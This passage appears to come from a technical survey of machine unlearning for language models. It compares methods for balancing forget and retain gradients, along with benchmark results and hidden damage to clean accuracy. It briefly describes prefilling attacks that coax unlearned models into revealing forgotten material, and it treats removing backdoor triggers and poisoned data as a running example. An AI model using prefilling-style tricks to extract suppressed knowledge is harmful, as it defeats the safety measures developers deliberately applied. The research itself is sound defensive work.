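| Phi-1.5 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.99 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.04 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.81 / 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

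With λ = 9, Mistral forgot nothing, while GPT2-XL forgot almost everything in the forget set and lost more than 60% of its utility.

The balance also shifts during training. Under gradient ascent, the forget gradient on the "Sports" logit grows about a hundredfold as the classifier forgets. If the retain gradient stayed the same size, λ would have to grow by the same factor to keep the balance. The retain gradient does grow, but only because the classifier has started to make mistakes on clean articles. NPO has the opposite problem, since its forget gradient shrinks and the retain loss increasingly determines the direction of training.

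Finally, the two gradients can point in opposing directions. Write g_f and g_r for the gradients of the forget and retain losses, and g = g_f + λg_r for their weighted sum. A small step θ ← θ − ηg changes the losses by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_f \approx -\eta\, g \cdot g_f, \qquad \Delta \mathcal{L}_r \approx -\eta\, g \cdot g_r$$

*CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recommender systems built from language models, uses this approximation to criticise fixed weights. The retain loss rises whenever g · g_r is negative. When the gradients conflict, g_f · g_r is negative, so a step that only forgets raises the retain loss. The term λg_r can compensate, but only if λ is large enough at that step.

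The forget and retain gradients often conflict. Cosine similarity measures this, from −1 when they point in opposite directions to 1 when they point in the same direction. Xiao and colleagues found an average similarity of −0.40 over 100 steps of gradient difference on the cybersecurity task. On TOFU, Wang and colleagues saw the similarity drop sharply during both gradient ascent and NPO while the retain loss rose.

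### The Pareto front

Suppose three runs with different values of λ leave the news classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 5% ASR, 88% and 1%, and 87% and 4%. The third result is worse than the second on both measures, so nobody should choose it. Of the other two, the first has higher accuracy and the second has lower ASR. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, and the Pareto front is the set of all such models. The developer still has to choose a model from the front, for example by taking the most accurate one with an ASR of at most 2%.

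Any model that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because a model that was at least as good on both losses and better on one would have a lower weighted sum. In principle, the developer can trace the Pareto front by training with many values of λ.

This guarantee applies only to the global minimum, which training a neural network seldom reaches. With gradient difference there may be no minimum, because negated cross-entropy can decrease without bound. If part of the Pareto front is non-convex, no value of λ leads to the points on that part. Bu and colleagues also point out that a model can be Pareto optimal and useless, such as one that still fits both the forget and retain sets perfectly. They extend the guarantee to loss weights that change during training, but their proof assumes that any point where training converges is a minimum of the weighted sum, which isn't true of neural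 networks in general.

### An example with two gradients

In a model with only two weights, the retain gradient might be g_r = (1, 0) and the forget gradient g_f = (−2, 2). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. Their plain sum, with λ = 1, is (−1, 2), which has an inner product of −1 with g_r, so a descent step using this sum raises the retain loss.

One remedy is to remove the part of g_f that opposes g_r by projection, which leaves (0, 2). Adding g_r gives (1, 2), which lowers both losses. Another remedy is to divide each gradient by its length before adding them. The forget gradient becomes about (−0.71, 0.71), and the retain gradient already has length 1. Their sum is about (0.29, 0.71), which also lowers both losses.

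| Update | Direction g | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, λ = 1 | (−1, 2) | +1.00η | −6.00η |
| Projected forget gradient alone | (0, 2) | 0 | −4.00η |
| Projected forget gradient plus g_r | (1, 2) | −1.00η | −2.00η |
| Sum of normalised gradients | (0.29, 0.71) | −0.29η | −0.83η |
| Weighted sum, λ = 3 | (1, 2) | −1.00η | −2.00η |

The normalised update has smaller effects mainly because it is a shorter vector, and a higher learning rate would make up for that.

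In the last row, a well-chosen λ gives exactly the same result as projection. Any λ between 2 and 4 lowers both losses here. The retain loss rises if λ is below 2, and the forget loss rises if it is above 4. But this range moves. If the forget gradient doubles to (−4, 4) later in training, λ has to lie between 4 and 8, and a fixed value of 3 now raises the retain loss.

### Projecting away the conflict

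PCGrad, short for "project conflicting gradients", comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. For unlearning, the procedure computes one gradient on a batch from the forget set and another on a batch from the retain set. If their inner product is negative, it replaces the forget gradient with

$$\tilde{g}_f = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

and otherwise leaves it alone. It then adds the retain gradient and takes the step.

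The original PCGrad treats all tasks alike and projects each gradient off the other. In the example, that would also change g_r to (0.5, 0.5) and give a sum of (0.5, 2.5). Xiao and colleagues project only the forget gradient, so a small step can't harm retention, but it may not reduce the forget loss. If g_r were (10, 0), the final update would be (10, 2), and the forget loss would rise.

Gradient rectified unlearning (GRU), the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the same projection but doesn't add the retain gradient afterwards, so its update in the example is (0, 2). A single small batch gives a noisy retain gradient, so GRU keeps a running average:

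$$\bar{g}_r \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\bar{g}_r + \gamma\, g_r$$

With a smaller γ, GRU averages gradients over more batches, but some of those gradients come from older versions of the model. GRU then shortens any update longer than a limit τ, because the approximation behind the projection holds only for small steps.

On TOFU, GRU improved forget quality and utility for all five forgetting methods tested. Forget quality is a p-value, reported here as a logarithm, so a perfect score is zero. For gradient ascent with Llama 2 on the 5% task, GRU raised the score from −16.93 to −3.52, a large gain, but the p-value is still well below 0.05. On the hazardous-knowledge questions and on MUSE, some of the gains in retention came with weaker forgetting.

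### Normalising the gradients

Bu and colleagues' method, normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), divides each gradient by its own length. In the notation used here, the update is

$$g = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} + \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}$$

which points in the same direction as a weighted sum with λ = ‖g_f‖/‖g_r‖. In the example this ratio is √8, or about 2.83, which lies between the limits of 2 and 4. When the gradients conflict, it is always the geometric mean of the two limits, so a small enough step improves both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposite.

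NGDiff also sets the learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss at the current weights and a short distance either way along the update, fits a parabola through the three values and moves to the minimum. Unlearning is very sensitive to the learning rate. On Phi-1.5, NGDiff failed to forget with a fixed rate of 0.00001, while a rate of 0.0001 cut utility roughly in half.

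On the 10% TOFU task, NGDiff reduced memorisation to below 0.05 on all five models. Utility was 0.75 on Phi-1.5, 0.79 on GPT2-XL, 0.72 on Llama 2 and almost 1.00 on Mistral. On these four models, NGDiff combined low memorisation and high utility far better than any of the three fixed weights did. On Falcon-1B, however, utility was 0.43, the same as with λ = 9, and memorisation was only slightly lower.

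The automatic learning rate accounts for part of this. Without it, utility on Phi-1.5 was 0.61. Normalising also undermines NPO, which slows unlearning by shrinking the gradient, because dividing the gradient by its length restores it to full size.

### Finding a common direction, or putting one goal first

*Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) adds a third objective, a KL divergence, to the forget and retain losses. Its method, MOLLM, computes a gradient for each loss, transforms each gradient so that it no longer conflicts with the others, and averages the results. The average is a common descent direction, which lowers all three losses if the step is small enough. Training can then reach a Pareto stationary point, where no direction improves every loss at once. Such a point may not be Pareto optimal, because a better model may exist farther away.

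*BLUR* (2025) puts forgetting first by arranging the losses in a hierarchy, an approach called bi-level optimisation. In its simplest version, this means minimising the forget loss and using the retain loss only to choose between models that forget equally well. BLUR can use different forget losses. Compared with the NPO baseline, BLUR with NPO reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 42.5% to 27.6% and raised MMLU accuracy from 40.0% to 48.4%. With RMU, it reduced biology accuracy from 31.2% to 26.9| and left MMLU accuracy practically unchanged, at 57.0% instead of 57.1%.

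Xiao and colleagues argue for the opposite order, with retention as the main task and forgetting as an auxiliary one that must not harm it. They first refine PCGrad by applying the projection separately to each module, so that a conflict in one module doesn't alter the update in another. Their own method, SAGO, compares the two gradients weight by weight. Where they have opposite signs, it uses only the retain gradient, and elsewhere only the forget gradient. In the two-gradient example, this gives (1, 2), the same result as projection.

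The table shows their results with three forget losses. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4% on biology and 59.8% on MMLU.

| Forget loss, with a retain loss added | Plain sum: biology / MMLU | PCGrad: biology / MMLU | SAGO: biology / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% / 25.1% | 24.5% / 53.0% | 26.0% / 54.1% |
| NPO | 30.5% / 38.2% | 32.9% / 55.4% | 30.0% / 56.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% / 26.7% | 28.7% / 56.4% | 28.2% / 57.4% |

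Most of the improvement comes from projection, and SAGO adds about one point of MMLU accuracy. SAGO helped more on RWKU, a benchmark in which the model had to forget 50 famous people but keep closely related knowledge. With gradient ascent, all three methods still severely damaged related knowledge, lowering its score from 85.1 before unlearning to 15.5 with the plain sum, 18.8 with PCGrad and 32.1 with SAGO.

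Xiao and colleagues also claim that SAGO's update is always closer to the retain gradient than PCGrad's when the two weights are equal. It was closer on average in their measurements, with a cosine similarity of 0.57 against 0.52, but it isn't always. If g_r = (1, 3) and g_f = (3, 1), the gradients don't conflict, so PCGrad adds them to get (4, 4), whose cosine similarity to g_r is 0.89. SAGO drops the retain gradient and uses (3, 1), whose similarity is 0.60.

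CURE, developed by Chen and colleagues, selects which parts of the network to change before updating them. It traces the attention heads and other modules that contribute most to predictions on the forget and retain sets, then sorts them into forget-specific, retain-specific and shared groups, each with its own update rule. Chen and colleagues report that CURE improves unlearning by 18% and utility by 6% over their baseline.

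Whether forgetting or retention should come first depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A developer removing a backdoor may accept slightly lower clean accuracy, because an attacker can exploit any part of the backdoor that remains. Someone removing a mildly annoying habit from a popular assistant would probably put retention first.

### More than two goals

In *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026) try to make a model forget the target material while keeping its general ability, still answering questions on neighbouring topics, and resisting prefilling attacks. In a prefilling attack, someone starts the model's answer with words such as "Sure, here are the details" so that it continues with the forgotten material.

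The researchers found that the gradients for these goals had cosine similarities of only 0.04 to 0.08. They attributed this to the mixed format of the data, since some goals used book chapters and others used questions and answers. Gradients this close to perpendicular barely help or hinder each other, though the researchers describe them as conflicting. After the researchers rewrote all the data as questions and answers, the similarities became strongly positive.

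Training then uses distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a frozen teacher. The teacher receives an instruction describing the desired behaviour, such as avoiding the Harry Potter books. The student receives only the question, so it has to learn the behaviour without the instruction. At each position, the loss compares the two models' logits for the K tokens each model ranks most likely. The student's list matters because it can include facts the student is meant to forget, which the teacher's list would leave out.

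The table gives the results for forgetting the Harry Potter books. Zhong and colleagues extended NGDiff and MOLLM to handle all the goals. Supervised fine-tuning means training towards refusals or correct answers.

| Method | Target knowledge (lower is better) | General knowledge | Neighbouring topics | Successful prefilling attacks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
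| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.3 | 49.6 | 50.7% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
| NGDiff | 13.6 | 83.3 | 37.7% | 17.9% | 60.8% |
| MOLLM | 19.9 | 83.6 | 57.4% | 69.2% | 60.8% |
| Two-way distillation | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5% | 12.5% | 59.2% |

Distillation gives the best balance, although the paper reports its attack rate for prefilling inconsistently, as 12.5% in the results table and 16.0% in the introduction. The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method, because NGDiff and MOLLM didn't use the standardised data. When Zhong and colleagues replaced their loss with an older one-way version and changed nothing else, the target score rose only from 2.7 to 3.2 and the attack rate stayed at 12.5%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the data, which could also be used with a weighted sum.

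### Do these methods beat a well-tuned λ?

NGDiff and PCGrad applied to the whole network both choose a new λ at every step. When the gradients conflict, PCGrad sets λ to 1 − (g_f · g_r)/‖g_r‖², which is 3 in the example. Their advantage over a fixed weight must come from adjusting λ during training, or from saving the developer a search. Only methods that treat parts of the network differently, such as SAGO, produce updates that no single λ could. Treating parts differently seems to matter less than removing the conflict. On the biology task with gradient ascent, PCGrad kept MMLU at 51.0% when applied to the whole network and 53.0% when applied to each module.

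A fair test would tune the fixed weight as much as the competing methods. In their main tables, Bu and colleagues compare NGDiff with only three widely spaced values of λ. On Llama 2, λ = 1 reduced utility too much and λ = 9 left most of the memorised answers in place, so a value between them might have done much better. On Phi-1.5, they also tried λ of about 2.3, which forgot effectively but kept less utility than NGDiff.

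Their image experiments support NGDiff more strongly. A classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then made to unlearn pictures of dogs. Its accuracy on the other classes was 93.1% with NGDiff and between 81.7% and 83.0% with the three fixed weights. Changing λ by a factor of 81 barely affected accuracy, so finer tuning of λ alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

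But a fixed weight can also outperform NGDiff. On the news articles in MUSE, λ = 9 removed all measured memorisation from Phi-1.5 and kept a utility of 0.28, compared with 0.37 before unlearning and 0.001 with NGDiff. Phi-1.5 had memorised very little of the news to begin with, so this case is unusual, but it contradicts the claim that NGDiff works well regardless of the model. Bu and colleagues themselves cite a study by Xin and colleagues in which fixed weights matched or beat more elaborate multi-task methods across language and vision experiments.

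Xiao and colleagues started with a weight of 1 on each loss and tried weights between 0.1 and 1 when they needed to match the amount of forgetting. This makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't search for the best retention a weighted sum can achieve. With gradient ascent, the plain sum left MMLU accuracy at 25.1%, about the level of guessing, so it was an easy baseline to beat. GRU also needs tuning, and Wang and colleagues searched 12 values of γ and 7 of τ, or up to 84 combinations. The results are good evidence that these methods beat a default λ, but much weaker evidence that they beat a λ tuned with equal care.

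The extra compute is moderate. A weighted sum needs only one stored gradient, because the software can add the losses before computing it. Projection and normalisation need both gradients separately. For a model with 7 billion weights, each gradient takes about 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, and GRU's running average takes about another 14 GB. Training only a small set of added weights, as Bu and colleagues did for their two largest models, makes these vectors far smaller.

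Computation increases less than memory use, since a weighted sum also has to process both batches. Bu and colleagues estimate that a normal training step takes three units of compute, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Setting the learning rate automatically takes two more forward passes, but doing so every tenth step raises the average only to 3.2 units. If a method really needs no tuning, it takes less compute than running five values of λ. Distillation adds a forward pass through the teacher, and Zhong and colleagues also used another language model to rewrite the data.

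Wang and colleagues' Unlearning with Control adjusts the balance between forgetting and retention after training by mixing the new and old weights as αθ_new + (1 − α)θ_old, so the developer can test many compromises without retraining. Lowering α moves the model back towards the old weights, which restores retention but also some of what the model had forgotten.

### What a retain set leaves unprotected

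All these methods measure harm on the retain set, so they can't detect harm elsewhere. In TOFU, the retain set consists of other invented authors, although the developer presumably also wants to preserve the model's grasp of science, history and everyday language. Wang and colleagues concede that GRU depends critically on the quality of the retain set.

Xiao and colleagues found that during gradient difference on the cybersecurity task, the combined update had an average cosine similarity of 0.42 with the retain gradient, so the typical step should have lowered the retain loss. Yet MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8% to 55.6%. The retain set was Wikipedia text, and becoming better at predicting it evidently didn't protect all the knowledge that MMLU tests. Part of the similarity may also be an artefact, because each update contains the gradient of the same small batch used for the comparison.

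Unlearning is especially likely to damage knowledge of topics close to the forget set. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, NGDiff left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 60.8%, but accuracy on neighbouring topics fell from 57.3% to 37.7%. A broad exam like MMLU has few questions about *Fantastic Beasts*, so it can't show that a model has lost knowledge of it along with Harry Potter. For the news classifier, the neighbours would be clean articles that contain words similar to the trigger, and the developer should include some in both her retain set and her tests.

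Even the retain set has only limited protection. When a model already fits its retain set well, the retain gradient is close to zero and consists mostly of noise from the choice of batch, so projecting away its direction achieves little. The retain loss can also rise because of its curvature, which the approximation ignores. In the two-gradient example, GRU's update (0, 2) should leave the retain loss unchanged. But if the loss curves upwards with a second derivative of 1 in this direction, a step with η = 0.1 raises it by 0.02, and these increases add up over many steps.

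Wang and colleagues propose task vector rectified unlearning (TRU) for cases where there is no retain set. TRU treats each forget example in turn as the one to remove and the others as a temporary retain set. It computes a task vector for that example, corrects it for conflict with the others, and then subtracts the average of all the corrected vectors. On the 10% TOFU task with Llama 2, utility was 0.47 with TRU and 0.29 with NPO, compared with 0.63 for the original model. The forget examples share the grammar and general style of what the model should keep, although they are an unusual guide to it.

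The retain set can also preserve a backdoor. If the developer samples the retain set from the original training data and fails to filter out a few poisoned articles, the retain loss trains the classifier to keep answering "Sports" when the trigger appears. A higher λ then makes the backdoor harder to unlearn, and projection removes the parts of the forget gradient that would have weakened it.

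## What does unlearning cost in clean accuracy, and where does the damage fall?

Unlearning often lowers a language model's score on a broad exam by only a few points, but the damage is rarely even, so that score can understate the harm. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang Huu-Tien and colleagues used nine methods to remove hazardous knowledge from the language model Zephyr. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points. When they added one term from the forget set to the same harmless questions, accuracy fell by 11.0 to 34.9 points.

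### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

TOFU has 20 questions about each of its 200 invented authors, so forgetting 10% of the authors means forgetting the answers to 400 questions. TOFU's utility score combines nine numbers, from three measures each applied to three groups of questions. The measures are the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a truth ratio that compares the probabilities of correct and false answers. The three groups cover the remaining invented authors, real authors, and facts about the world.

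In MUSE, the model should unlearn BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books so that it no longer continues their passages word for word or answers questions about them. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers usually pair it with MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects.

Results on these benchmarks have been hard to compare because researchers used different methods, benchmarks and measures. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines nine methods, 16 measures and all three benchmarks in one software framework. It also compares eight methods on the 10% TOFU task, using a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and 27 tuning trials per method.

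In the table, forgetting combines four measures of how little the model retains about the forgotten authors. Utility combines TOFU's utility score with a test for gibberish, relative to the original model. Privacy measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one under membership inference attacks, which test whether an example was in the training data. The overall scores are harmonic means, so one low component pulls the whole score down.

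| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL (imitates its own predictions with the unwanted token suppressed) | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
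| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know", cross-entropy | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", DPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

On TOFU, SimNPO and NPO lost almost no utility, while RMU lost 39%. Yet RMU was among the least damaging methods in the Zephyr experiment, where MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 56.8%. One likely reason is that TOFU requires the model to forget some invented authors and remember others of the same kind, whereas RMU is meant to disrupt a model's knowledge of a whole subject.

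The ranking of methods depends on whether the score includes privacy. Gradient difference ranks last when it does and first when it doesn't. The retrained model, which is the ideal for data deletion, scores 0.47 without privacy, behind six of the eight methods. (That figure follows from its forgetting and utility scores. Dorna and colleagues print 0.58, apparently carried over from the three-part ranking.) The two-part score therefore rewards forgetting beyond the level of a model that never saw the data. This is a fault in data deletion, but a developer removing a behaviour may want the extra forgetting.

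The privacy scores may also be worse than they need to be. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer in practice has no retrained model to compare against. This favours aggressive settings, and a milder run of NPO might have resembled the retrained model more closely.

A poor measure of forgetting can make any loss of utility seem worthwhile. Dorna and colleagues tested their measures on 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that hadn't. One of these measures, extraction strength, is based on how little of an answer the model needs before it completes the rest. Given one model from each group, word overlap correctly identified the one with the knowledge 79% of the time, compared with 92% for extraction strength and 95% for the truth ratio.

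### Percentage points and percentage retained

The same drop in accuracy can seem small or large depending on how it is reported. If accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, the model has lost 4 percentage points and retained 95% of its original accuracy (76/80). It also makes a fifth more mistakes, because its error rate has risen from 20% to 24%.

The utility column in the table gives the proportion retained. Huu-Tien and colleagues use a "reduction rate", which is the percentage of the original accuracy that is lost. When harmless questions contain a term from the forget set, this rate averages 43.3% for their six NPO, DPO and SimNPO variants, which is an average loss of 26.0 percentage points.

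Guessing makes retention percentages harder to interpret. One of these models fell from 59.8% to 24.9% on questions with four options, so it retained 42% of its accuracy but did no better than guessing. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing before taking the ratio gives a fairer measure. The largest ordinary MMLU loss in the experiment was 4.9 points, from 58.4% to 53.5%, which is 92% retention without the subtraction and 85% with it. The same correction applies to a news classifier with four equally common classes.

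### What an average hides

Huu-Tien and colleagues also tested their models on eight other benchmarks, covering truthfulness, toxic text, common sense, science and reading. DPO with refusals as the preferred answers and a mean-squared-error retain loss lowered the average score by 2.7 points. But the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 9.4 points, from 66.1% to 56.7%, while WinoGrande, another such test, fell by only 0.2.

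Gains on one test can also offset drops on others when scores are averaged. NPO with a KL retain loss lowered the model's scores by about 2 points each on CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage. The average fell by only 0.4 points because the score on a truthfulness test rose by 4.4.

The same thing happens inside TOFU's utility score. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 on the 5% task, all eight methods lowered the truth ratio for the remaining invented authors, from 0.53 to between 0.46 and 0.49, and raised it for real authors. With NPO, the plain average over invented authors, real authors and world facts rose slightly, from 0.549 to 0.555, even though the model got worse on the invented authors, the group most similar to the forget set. With PDU on Llama 2, the truth ratio for the remaining invented authors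 fell from 0.46 to 0.35, while the ratios for real authors and world facts rose.

Unlearning can also damage neighbouring knowledge outside TOFU. Zhong and colleagues warn that a model made to forget the Harry Potter books may also refuse harmless questions about *Fantastic Beasts*. Because existing benchmarks cover such topics only partly, the researchers added their own training data and tests. They used another language model to suggest topics for the training data that were close to the forgotten material but outside it.

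A model can lose fluency after unlearning and still score well on factual tests. Qin and colleagues show hand-picked answers from models trained on the 10% TOFU task. When asked which award a forgotten author had won, a model trained with gradient difference repeated the word "Christmas", but it still gave the correct title of the latest book by an author it was supposed to remember. A model trained with NPO also produced gibberish on the award question, and it invented a plausible but wrong title for the book. A factual test on the retain set would detect only the invented title, so Dorna and colleagues include the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors in their utility score.

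Multiple-choice exams can miss such failures because the usual scoring only compares the probabilities of the listed answers. A model could do well and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph. Neither MMLU nor TOFU's utility score tests whether a model can follow an instruction such as "answer in two sentences" or carry a calculation through several steps, so good results on them are no evidence that these abilities survived unlearning.

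### Harmless questions that contain a forgotten word

To test the effect of a single word, Huu-Tien and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in the biology forget set. In one example, the term became an option in an unrelated question about the effects of facial nerve compression.

The original model's score rose slightly on the altered questions, from 58.4% to 59.8%, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The unlearned models did far worse. In the table, WMDP is the average score over biology and cybersecurity, and a lower score means more forgetting. KL and MSE (mean squared error) are retain losses that keep the model's predictions close to those of the reference model. RSV is a variant of RMU that pushes activations a fixed distance in a random direction. The last two columns show results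 with random noise augmentation (RNA), the remedy Huu-Tien and colleagues propose.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with forgotten term | WMDP, with RNA | MMLU with forgotten term, with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | – | – |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 29.8% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 30.0% | 56.6% |
| RSV | 28.4% | 56.6% | 48.8% | 29.6% | 56.4% |
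| NPO + KL | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 27.7% | 48.0% |
| NPO + MSE | 26.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% | 28.8% | 46.3% |
| DPO + KL | 27.1% | 53.7% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 47.1% |
| DPO + MSE | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO + KL | 26.8% | 55.9% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 41.9% |
| SimNPO + MSE | 27.1% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 28.7% | 52.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points on ordinary questions and 21.8 points on questions with the forgotten term across the nine methods. The RMU family lost less accuracy than the others. But Adaptive RMU and NPO + MSE had almost the same accuracy on questions with the forgotten term, so the type of method isn't the only factor.

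#### Forgotten words as triggers

Huu-Tien and colleagues explain the result by comparing unlearning to planting a backdoor. RMU trains the model to produce a random point in activation space whenever it reads text from the forget set. The forget set corresponds to the poisoned data, its words to the triggers, and the random point to the attacker's target class. The retain loss acts as a defence because it trains the model to behave normally on everything else. A forgotten word disrupts whatever the model is doing, but the comparison doesn't imply an attacker or a new malicious ability.

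Let z be the unlearned model's activations at one layer on a harmless question. Adding a forgotten word changes them to z + ε. Huu-Tien and colleagues treat ε as random noise with mean zero and variance η in every direction. If ε is small, the output changes by about

$$\Delta \approx J^{\top}\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta) \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J$$

where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. A larger η means a larger random shift in the output and more wrong answers. This suggests that RMU should do more harm when its target lies further out, at a larger c. Their measurements agree: accuracy on the altered questions fell as c rose.

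NPO and DPO have no random target, so the comparison needs another step. Huu-Tien and colleagues add small random noise v, with variance μ, to the activations on a forget example. The expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(z+v)\right] \approx \ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and Tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries, is positive if the loss curves upwards. Noise therefore raises the loss, which is also the aim of NPO. But this doesn't prove the converse, that a method which raises the loss must do so by adding something like noise. The accuracy figures show that NPO and DPO share the weakness, whatever the mechanism.

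Huu-Tien and colleagues also inserted different two-word phrases from the forget set and found that phrases more typical of their source document did more damage. This suggests that the forgotten words themselves cause the harm, since the pattern would be hard to explain if any strange answer option could confuse the models.

#### Adding random noise

RNA changes only the retain loss. For each retain example, it runs the frozen reference model, adds a fresh random vector with variance ν to the activations at one layer, and trains the model to match the resulting activations or predictions, which are a slightly noisy version of its old behaviour. Huu-Tien and colleagues argue that this makes forgotten words stand out less from ordinary ones. RNA requires no extra pass through the network.

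They also estimate the probability P that, after RNA, a forgotten word no longer raises the loss on a harmless question. With ρ as the length of the loss gradient when the word is present divided by its length when the word is absent, the variances in their proof give

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu\,(1+\rho^2)}}$$

The published formula uses 1 + ρ instead of √(1 + ρ²), which makes P somewhat too high. If ν = η and ρ = 1, it gives 0.35 instead of 0.30. With either formula, P stays below one half however much noise RNA adds, because even very strong noise would only mask the word's effect and make the loss as likely to rise as to fall.

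This is a weak guarantee, and it doesn't limit how large the remaining changes can be. The proof also assumes that the trained model's own activations are noisy, whereas RNA adds noise only to the reference model during training. The main evidence for RNA is therefore experimental.

In those experiments, RNA raised average accuracy on the altered questions from 38.0% to 50.8% and left ordinary MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. The benefit varied widely across methods. DPO + MSE rose from chance level to 56.0%, while NPO + MSE gained only 3.1 points. For SimNPO + KL, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, reached 45.4%, compared with 41.9% for RNA.

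RNA also weakened forgetting slightly. The average WMDP score rose from 27.3% to 28.8%, and the score for DPO + MSE rose from 25.9% to 29.2%. The models relearned the hazardous knowledge faster when retrained on it.

Huu-Tien and colleagues inserted phrases of 2, 4, 8 and 16 words, and RMU's accuracy fell from 52.7% with the shortest to 41.8% with the longest. RNA slightly lowered RMU's accuracy at every length, but it raised DPO + MSE's by 19.6 points at 16 words. The figures for Adaptive RMU at 8 and 16 words are unreliable, because the RNA scores are identical to those at 2 and 4 words and don't match the gains printed beside them.

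After a backdoored classifier unlearns a trigger, the trigger word can still cause errors. If the developer trains the news classifier towards random outputs whenever the rare word appears, the classifier may stop answering "Sports" but still misclassify the article. Training towards the correct label avoids teaching the classifier to associate the word with random outputs.

### Why the damage spreads

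The model uses many of the same weights for the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. The RMU runs on Zephyr changed only three layers, but every question passes through them. Attention also carries information from earlier words to later ones, so a disturbance that starts at "SARS-CoV-2" can reach the point where the model chooses its answer.

Training too long or too hard makes this worse. In the OpenUnlearning comparison, the retrained model had a forgetting score of 0.31, while gradient difference reached 0.97. If the aim was to delete the data, going past 0.31 did more damage without bringing the model closer to its target. Dorna and colleagues suggest stopping once the model's behaviour has returned to its default state, although it is hard to tell when that has happened without a retrained model. For backdoors, a more practical signal is when triggered accuracy catches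 up with clean accuracy on a validation set, since little is then left to repair.

RMU needs a larger coefficient c in later layers, which makes forgotten words more disruptive, so Huu-Tien and colleagues recommend unlearning at an earlier layer.

A narrow retain set can leave the damage uncorrected. The retain set in the Zephyr experiment was WikiText, a 2016 collection of Wikipedia articles, and scientists didn't name SARS-CoV-2 until 2020. The term therefore appeared only in the texts the model was trained to forget. WMDP's own biology retain set wouldn't necessarily solve this, because its creators used keywords to filter out topics related to the test questions.

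The obvious correction is to add harmless examples that contain the forgotten words. Zhong and colleagues do something similar with pairs of related harmful and harmless examples, such as one about making a cyberweapon and one about general principles of computer security. For the news classifier, the retain set could include the trigger word in correctly labelled articles from all four classes.

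### How tuning on the test set flatters a method

Suppose the developer trains ten versions of the news classifier with different values of λ, and all ten have a true clean accuracy of 88%. She tests each on 1,000 articles. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1 point, since √(0.88 × 0.12/1,000) ≈ 0.010. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 89.6% on average, and reporting that score would understate the damage by 1.6 points. In practice, the classifiers would make many of the same mistakes, so the bias would be smaller. It would still favour the method with the most trials.

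Choosing the stopping point in this way has the same effect. The best step at which to stop gradient ascent differs from task to task, so a researcher who tests every checkpoint and reports the best has used the test results to choose it. Choosing by TOFU's forget quality also requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have.

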